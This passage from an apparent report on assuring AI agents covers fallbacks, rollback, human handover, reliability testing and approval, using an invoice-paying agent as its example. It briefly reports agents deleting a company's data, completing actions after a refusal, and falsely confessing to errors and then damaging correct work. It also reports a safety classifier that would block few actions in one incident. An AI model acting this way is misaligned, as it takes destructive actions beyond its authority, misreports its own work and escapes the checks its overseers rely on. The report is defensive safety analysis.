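| Finish the current step | Settles the seventh payment and records it | If that invoice is fraudulent, the agent completes the fraud |
| Drop to read-only | The agent can look up the seventh payment and report to staff | Invoices stay unpaid, and a faulty agent can still mislead staff |

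If the record is stale, the agent should probably start no new payments, look up the seventh payment at the bank, and then stay read-only until staff take over. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, it should lose all access, and separate software or a person should look up the payment. The safe state therefore depends on why the agent left its domain, which may not be clear at first.

Fallbacks can also be gradual, since tighter limits on what the agent can do on its own may be enough. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the last resort is a "minimal risk condition", a term from automated driving for a stable state such as a car parked at the roadside.

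Undoing work can itself cause damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake. They often accepted the blame and damaged work that had been correct. A gate that intercepted irreversible actions cut this over-correction by about 72%, even though many agents still confessed to errors they had not made. An agent should have evidence that a step was wrong before reversing it.

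### Transactions, compensation and checkpoints

Databases avoid half-finished work with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a transfer between two accounts fails partway, the database restores both balances. This is harder when the changes involve different companies or take a long time.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car. A long-established method called a saga handles such cases by dividing the job into small transactions and pairing each with a compensating action, such as cancelling the flight. RAC logs every tool call. If a step fails, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

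A compensating action does not always restore the original state. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and a supplier may take weeks to return a payment. If the action fails, the system reports the error to the user. If the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplification. For an operating domain, it would be safer to assume that the tool's effects are permanent.

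A checkpoint is a saved state to which the agent can return. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which software can restore only partly. Nobody can recall an email that someone has read or a document that has leaked, or recover a deleted file that has no backup. Some routine engineering steps are also permanent, such as dropping a database column, which deletes all the data in it.

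Restoring a checkpoint can even make an agent repeat an action that affects the outside world. If the invoice agent returns to a checkpoint from before the seventh payment, it may send that payment again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the system must record which of its actions have already had outside effects.

### How well agents recover

Checkpoints work well when software controls everything the agent changes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 82 long engineering tasks. The system saves the agent's context and working files at each step, and the agent can choose to return to an earlier step, carrying a short note of what went wrong. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 87.8%, compared with 62.2% when the agent could not go back. Of 50 runs that were already stuck, agents with checkpoints rescued 30% and agents without them rescued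 8%.

In one task, an agent repaired some software correctly but then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. When the agent could only continue from that point, it created replacements that did not match the originals. Starting over recovered the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 attempts finished the task. With a checkpoint, the agent went back to just before the mistake and completed the task.

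The system has to roll back the agent's context and files together. When it rolled back only the context, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for carrying on. The files still contained changes from the abandoned attempt, but the context no longer included the steps that had made them. Restoring the files alone gave 65.9%, only slightly better than carrying on.

Outside services are a harder test. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, broke the connection at different moments while agents did office tasks in simulated systems. The table shows how often two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered on four multi-step tasks. It counts only cases in which the agent could do the task when no fault occurred.

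| Method | Fault before any change | Fault during the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a reference number | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The reference number is meant to let the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeated request. This works only if the service supports it, and few of the services in the test did. Across all twelve tasks, agents using reference numbers recovered from a lost confirmation 33% of the time. When the researchers made every service recognise repeats, the recovery rate rose to 97%, with no duplicated actions. When Gemini simply tried again, it duplicated an action in 66% of trials.

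For the invoice agent, the bank would have to reject a second payment with the same reference. The reference should include the invoice number. Sah and colleagues generated their references from the details of the request, so two genuine payments of the same amount to one supplier could look like a repeat.

An interruption during a change was the worst case because it left the system partly changed. Checking first let the agent recover in only one of the four tasks, where it could see what already existed and safely continue. In another, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. The study used simulated services and one fault at a time, so real outages could be harder to recover from.

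Few agent systems can return to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects on the outside world.

### Handing over to a person

Direct measurements of how quickly and accurately people take over from agents seem to be scarce. The test incidents give some idea of what happens without live supervision. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left time to intervene. But Anthropic didn't find the first three incidents until a review in late July, although the earliest of them dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach by then had not noticed either. Anthropic found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened.

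Other failures happen too fast for a person to interrupt. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds. A person can prevent an action like that only if the system holds it until they reply.

Holding every action for approval can also lead to what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click approve by reflex. The paper recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. How an action is handled depends on how much harm it could do and whether anyone can undo it.

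Automatic sorting can miss a lot. Anthropic tested the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code's automatic mode on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in one and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third, perhaps because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

Even a careful reviewer gets little practice at spotting bad requests. If one request in 500 is bad and a reviewer sees 50 a day, a bad one comes up about once every ten working days. Staff on the Kelana Jaya line were also unprepared for rare handovers. A company could insert fake bad requests to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

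The approval also has to control the action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that an agent paused for approval can still complete another action from the same step, so a refusal can come too late. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes recording the person's decision inside the workflow and enforcing it where the irreversible action happens. It also warns that ordinary logs may keep the decision but not the evidence the person saw.

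Whoever takes over the invoice batch needs to know which limit failed, which payments the bank has confirmed, which one is uncertain, and how long they have to decide. This information should come from the guard's log and the bank, because the agent's report may be wrong.

### Staffing a control centre for agents

Suppose a company runs 100 agents. Each needs help once every four hours, and a person takes six minutes on average to handle each request. That makes 25 requests and 150 minutes of work every hour, which takes the full time of two and a half people.

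Three people could only just keep up with the requests, and agents would wait a long time. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait, assuming requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others.

| Staff | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4 minutes |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 | 19 seconds |

These figures are for a team in which anyone can handle any request. Metro controllers all know the same line, but general-purpose agents may need help with anything from accounts to software. If requests were split equally among five fields, and each of the same five people could handle only one field, agents would wait six minutes on average.

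Requests also won't always arrive independently. If a shared service failed and all 100 agents stopped at once, five people would need two hours to clear the queue. Each agent's safe state would have to remain safe for at least that long without attention. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about 4.8 people working 35-hour weeks, so five desks would need about 24 people.

### Which actions need a fallback first

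This evidence suggests that an action without a tested fallback should be outside the agent's domain or require prior approval. The fallback may be a checkpoint, a compensating action or a safe way to stop, as long as it works for that action. Testing is needed because a fallback can fail, as the exit command did in the fourth incident. For the invoice agent, testing would include cutting the connection before, during and after a payment, and checking the bank's records each time.

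*POLAR* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier undo systems for agents let people audit a rollback only after the action has run. Its own method checks a proposed sequence of tool calls before it runs, but does not simulate the full state that would result.

By this rule, the invoice agent should not send even a small payment on its own if the bank pays it immediately. The wholesaler could ask the bank to hold each batch of ten until staff release it. Staff already compare every ten payments with the invoices, so the check would take no longer, but they could now cancel a mistaken payment before any money left. However, the hold would delay payments. A batch finished late on Friday might wait until Monday, and the wholesaler could miss a discount for early payment.

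A general-purpose agent loses more of its usefulness. It could still read, write drafts, edit files that have saved versions and work in test copies. It would need approval to email strangers, publish anything, buy things or delete data that has no backup, which are some of the main reasons for having an assistant. If it took ten such actions an hour and each approval needed a minute, one person approving full-time could serve at most six agents.

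Extra review can also make an agent worse at its job. Zhuang and colleagues had a second model check every proposed action and reject any that looked unsafe. With these checks, GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks, while a smaller model did about as well as before.

Owners can recover some of the lost usefulness by making more actions reversible. Software could move deleted files to a store that the agent cannot empty, or hold outgoing email for ten minutes so someone can cancel it. The store takes up space and the email arrives later, but neither measure requires a person to approve each action.

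## What evidence would justify approving a bounded agent, and when would approval lapse?

For an owner deciding whether to approve an agent that has limits, a guard and tested fallbacks, the simplest evidence would be a long series of tests without a serious failure. But no test lasts long enough to rule out very rare failures, so railways also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and built the system. An agent's owner can get such evidence for the guard, but hardly any for the model.

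### How much testing can show

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn)

If λ is 3/n, this probability is about 5%. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise this to about 4.7 billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby use a looser standard, an even chance that the next billion hours will also be free of failures, and still arrive at about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

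Targets this strict have a practical basis. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that even with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, one critical system carried on each of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once across the fleet in 30 years. They also cite a requirement of 10⁻¹² per hour for a safety processor on urban trains, which would take about 340 million years to demonstrate by testing alone.

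Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

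### Why an agent may be easier to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe an exception for programs that act rarely and so have few chances to fail. If a flight control program acts on ten readings a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it fails on fewer than one in a billion ten-hour flights would take over a million years. For a program that acts once a day, the same calculation gives 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that such programs usually take longer to run, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

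The wholesaler's invoice agent is slow in this sense. Suppose it makes 20 payments each working day, or 5,000 a year, and the wholesaler wants at most a 1% chance of a wrong payment in a year. The agent may make no more than two wrong payments in a million. Showing that it meets this limit takes 1.5 million test payments without an error. At one minute per payment, a single copy of the agent would need nearly three years, but 100 copies would need about ten days.

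A language model is unlikely to handle 1.5 million invoices without a mistake, and the wholesaler doesn't have that many invoices with known correct answers. These are bigger obstacles than machine time. Software could generate the invoices from templates, but invoices from the same template would not be independent tests.

The tests also have to resemble the agent's real work. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

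### What design evidence adds

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how knowledge of a system's design reduces the testing needed. Without that knowledge, n hours of operation without failure support a prediction of about n more failure-free hours. If engineers have examined the system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more.

An aircraft maker can build up evidence of safety in stages. If a new type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin. Each year's flying then supports a prediction for the next. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, points out that early passengers take a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

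To gain this confidence, engineers make three checks, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

| Check | Guard | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The specification meets the requirements | Staff can read each rule, and software can look for gaps | Nobody has a full specification of its behaviour |
| The program meets its specification | Tests and proofs | Tests only |
| Anything nobody asked for is harmless | The program is small and contains little else | Most of its abilities have nothing to do with invoices |

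The last check is especially difficult for a general-purpose model, which can write software, give medical advice and imitate a supplier's emails. The wholesaler wants none of these abilities. Nobody can remove them reliably, but most can do little damage if the model lacks the necessary tools.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a failure rate of about 10⁻³ as weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ as modest and 10⁻⁹ as strong. An owner could probably show weak assurance for a model's judgement by testing. A small guard backed by proofs could reach a higher level, provided its records are correct.

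### Adding up three layers

An agent's owner also needs to know what the separate safeguards achieve together. Bensalem and colleagues calculate this for their three layers. If the layers hold on a given task with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 0.99 for each layer, this gives 0.97, which allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. An agent that does 20 tasks a day could fail three times a week.

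This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, the probability that no layer fails is 0.99³, or about 0.9703, which is barely higher. Each layer deals with a different danger, so a failure in any one makes the task unsafe.

For the same reason, a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. In the robot example, Bensalem and colleagues assume probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, which guarantee a combined probability of at least 0.77. If failing sensors reduce the second probability to 0.75, the guarantee falls to 0.62. Raising the other two to 0.99 then raises it only to 0.73. These figures are illustrative and loosely based on published results for other systems.

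When several layers fail on the same task, fewer tasks are affected in total than if each layer failed on a different one. Bensalem and colleagues present a second formula, which allows for failures shared by two layers, as another lower bound. But it can be too high, because it counts a task on which all three layers fail as safe. In the robot example it gives 0.830, while their exact calculation gives 0.826. An assessor should use the simpler bound unless there is enough data for the exact calculation.

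That data is hard to get because standard methods assume separate, comparable trials, while each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. Bensalem and colleagues know of no method that handles both this dependence and failures shared between layers, and they describe their formulas as a target for certification rather than certificates ready for use. An owner could avoid part of the problem by counting each whole task as one trial and starting it with an empty context.

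### When safeguards fail together

How much a backup helps depends on whether it fails independently of the system it backs up. Suppose two programs each check every payment for fraud, and each misses one fraudulent payment in 100. As with the two channels of an obstacle detector, both will miss only one fraudulent payment in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but more if they share a weakness.

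The owner can't settle this with a short test. Showing that both programs miss the same payment in fewer than one in 10,000 fraud cases takes about 30,000 fraudulent payments without a joint miss. The owner would need just as many to test the pair without assuming anything about independence. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that, at the failure rates aircraft need, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of critical software fail independently. They also do not think that general arguments for independence are strong enough to replace an experiment.

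Using different versions of the software is still worthwhile, as *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. But the safety case cannot multiply the two versions' failure rates without a good reason.

For the invoice agent, a wrong supplier record could cause the model, the guard and the employee who approves a payment to make the same error, because all three may read it. The phone call to confirm bank details is therefore a better second check than another model reading the same database.

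### Covering the domain

A measured failure rate depends on the mix of tasks in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs would measure 94% accuracy, and one with the opposite mix would measure 86%. Using the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%.

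Wiesbrock's method describes an operating domain as a tree of objects and their properties, along with how often each occurs. In his main example, a driverless train, the tree includes the type of line, the length and curvature of each piece of track, signals, road crossings and weather.

Engineers give the overall frequency of each property and a simple rule for any that are related, such as that faster lines have gentler curves, because there are too many combinations to assign each one a probability by hand. An algorithm then finds joint probabilities that follow the rule as closely as the stated frequencies allow. Engineers can loosen the rule by adding random variation. Software draws test scenes from the resulting probabilities, so more common situations appear more often.

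Wiesbrock also provides formulas for how many tests are needed. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100 tasks and the system's true failure rate is half that. If the testers accept a 5% chance of rejecting this system and a 5% chance of passing one that is exactly at the limit, they need about 3,100 tests. The shorter test used earlier, 299 runs without a failure, also has about a 5% chance of passing a system at the limit, but it would reject this better system 78% of the time.

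The wholesaler could build such a model from its past invoices, including the share that involve foreign suppliers, partial deliveries and credit notes. It would also need separate targets for rare but dangerous cases. If one payment in 1,000 follows a change of bank details and the agent gets all of these wrong, its overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Wiesbrock similarly argues that a low average rate of missed people on the track could hide a much higher rate for people with dark skin.

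The method depends on good frequencies, which nobody has for new kinds of task. It also assumes that engineers can divide the domain finely enough that all cases in a class are about equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but reports that even rough models gave better estimates than tests chosen to cover combinations. The pair tests described earlier are therefore useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how often they will happen.

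*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) searches directly for conditions in which a system fails. A language model chooses a condition, a tool turns it into a test, and a statistical model uses the result to estimate where other failures are likely. The statistical model sometimes overrides the language model's choice.

The researchers first tried this on a program that recognises coloured digits, after leaving some of the 100 combinations of digit and colour out of its training. The search worked much better when they had left out a whole digit or a whole colour than when they had left out ten combinations at random. The search can follow a pattern of failures, but isolated failures are hard to predict from their neighbours.

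The next test used software that detects other aircraft from camera images. Five properties, including cloud cover, season and background, gave 1,440 combinations. The search found failures faster when the statistical model's choices overrode the language model's than when random choices did. With no overrides, it found far fewer failures. Letting the language model choose when to consult the statistical estimates also worked worse than overriding it.

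Martin and colleagues still needed a person to choose the five properties, so their search could not find a danger that depended on a sixth. An image generator made the test scenes, so some failures may reflect odd images rather than real weather. The results are also a poor guide to the failure rate in service, because the search deliberately targets failures. An agent's owner would do best to search for failures first, then measure the failure rate on a fresh, representative sample.

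### A safety case for the invoice agent

The three levels of a railway safety case could fit an agent as follows.

| Level and author | Claim | Evidence | Conditions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by its developer | This version makes mistakes at stated rates on stated kinds of task | Test results, known weaknesses, version record | Do not rely on the model to enforce limits |
| Agent product, by its vendor | No payment reaches the bank unless the guard has allowed it | Proofs and fault tests of the guard, attempts to bypass it | Give the agent no other route to the bank; keep the records up to date |
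| Deployment, by the wholesaler | Wrong payments are rare and small enough for this company | Tests on past invoices, trial running, interrupted payments | Staff confirm bank details by phone, count deliveries and review each batch |

Only the deployment case could justify switching the agent on, because only the wholesaler knows its suppliers and staff. The developer's case would probably contain the least certain claims, since it has to describe a model that customers use for almost anything.

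The hazard analysis would also need new questions. Engineers traditionally ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also have to ask what would happen if it were deceptive, biased or offensive. The invoice agent sends questions to finance staff, so the wholesaler should consider what a false message could persuade them to approve.

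The wholesaler could then estimate how many wrong payments will get through. Suppose the model proposes a wrong payment for one invoice in 200, or 25 a year, and the guard stops 49 of every 50. About one wrong payment would reach a supplier every two years, and each could be for up to €1,000 without needing approval.

The figure of 49 in 50 is the weak point because it has to hold for mistakes the model really makes. A guard may stop nearly every wrong payment that testers invent but miss many of the model's own, for example if both rely on the same out-of-date record. For the wholesaler to be 95% confident that the guard misses fewer than one in 50, it would have to stop 149 of the model's real mistakes in a row. At 25 mistakes a year, that would take about six years. Running the model on old invoices would be quicker, but the wholesaler would first have to restore the records as they stood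 on each date.

Recent safety arguments for AI differ in what they rely on. The safe.trAIn project's 2025 example case relies on its list of known AI weaknesses, because no simple guard can check a vision system's output. Bensalem and colleagues' 2026 robot example assigns a probability to each layer, but has no test data from the robot itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range between relying fully on an AI system's good behaviour and not relying on it at all. The invoice agent's safety case could avoid relying on the agent for the payment limits, because the guard enforces them. It would have to rely on the agent to some extent to notice unusual invoices, and would need the kind of evidence that safe.trAIn collected to justify doing so.

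### Who could assess it

Agents seem to have no established equivalent of a railway's independent assessor, but several organisations could do part of the work. Governments have set up bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect to help by developing assessment methods and studying the AI systems that others incorporate into their own. Such a body could examine a widely used model, but not every company that pays invoices with it. A specialist safety firm could assess the agent product. The wholesaler's auditors already know how payment fraud happens and could check the deployment, although they would need help with the statistics.

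The assessor would need the exact model version, the guard's code and logs, and the right to run their own tests. Wiesbrock recommends that testers describe the domain separately from the developers. If both use the same data, the tests will share any gaps in the training. An assessor who earns most of their income from one vendor would be a poor choice, however competent.

### Intended purpose in European law

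The European Union's AI Act also ties many of its duties to a system's intended purpose. It defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A vendor therefore can't limit an agent to invoices in the manual while advertising it for every office task.

This definition is less exact than an operating domain. "Office assistant" could be an intended purpose, but no guard could test whether an action falls within it. Under the Act, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk use that the provider did not intend. The wholesaler would take on these duties if it began ranking job applicants with its agent. Paying supplier invoices is not among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, so the duties probably would not apply to the invoice agent.

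An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For most of the listed uses, the provider will carry out the assessment itself, so the assessment will be less independent than in railway practice. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

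### When approval should lapse

An agent's model is likely to change more often than a train's signalling. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) propose a way for railways to keep approving learned software as it changes. They expect updates because operators discover faults, the surroundings change, or the law requires new tests.

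In this process, engineers test each retrained model on its own, then in simulation, then with the real computers and sensors. Next, the model runs on a train in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but controls nothing. It controls a train on a test track only after this. An independent assessor reviews the updated safety case before the model enters service, and monitoring in service supplies data for the next version.

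The safety case is a structured diagram that links each claim to its evidence, so engineers can see which claims a change affects. Zeller and colleagues had not yet tried the whole process when they published it. They left open how to update the safety case automatically when the domain changes, and how an assessor could reuse earlier results. They also doubted that anyone could fully automate the safety analysis.

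Shadow mode would suit the invoice agent. A new model could propose payments while the old one continued to make them, and staff would examine any differences. At 20 payments a day, it would take 15 working days to gather the 299 payments that could support a claim of fewer than one error in 100. A claim of fewer than one in 1,000 would take about seven months, unless the wholesaler also tested the new model on old invoices.

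Other changes affect different parts of the case.

| Change | What the owner can no longer rely on | What to do before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The measured error rates | Repeat the domain tests and run in shadow mode |
| New tool | The list of the worst things the agent could do | Repeat the hazard analysis, add guard rules and test the fallback |
| New users or suppliers | The assumed mix of tasks | Update the domain model and add tests where needed |
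| Changed guard rule | Proofs and tests that involve the rule | Repeat them, and check the rule against past payments |
| Higher payment limit | The estimate of the largest loss | Decide again whether the company could bear it |
| New bank or accounting software | The checks on records and interrupted payments | Repeat the interruption tests |

A model update needs new measurements even if the vendor describes it as an improvement. Bensalem and colleagues note that the structure of their argument still holds after an update, but the probabilities in it may no longer be dependable. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this happens with ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. Evidence about the guard remains valid because the guard has not changed, which is another reason to keep the guard separate from the model.

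New users can raise the failure rate of an unchanged agent. Suppose the agent makes errors on 0.1% of domestic invoices and 2% of foreign ones. If 5% of invoices are foreign, the overall error rate is about 0.2%. At a new subsidiary where half the invoices are foreign, the rate would be 1.05%, more than five times as high. The owner can use Wiesbrock's method to recalculate the rate this way from old test results, but only if those tests included enough foreign invoices.

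Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Suppliers adopt new invoice formats, and criminals learn what the guard allows. The owner should therefore set limits in advance for suspending the agent. If the guard ever lets through a payment that breaks an exact rule, the agent should stop at once, because the case included the claim that this could not happen.

The case already allows for some mistakes by the model, so it needs a numerical limit on them. At 25 wrong proposals a year, the model would make about two a month. Seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100, so seven would be a reasonable point to suspend the agent and investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend investigating smaller failures too, as airlines do, because these failures may reveal a fault before it causes serious harm.

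The vendor may also withdraw the approved model before the wholesaler has finished testing its replacement. The old model's approval does not cover the new one, so finance staff would have to pay the invoices manually until the tests were complete. The wholesaler should check from time to time that staff can still do this.
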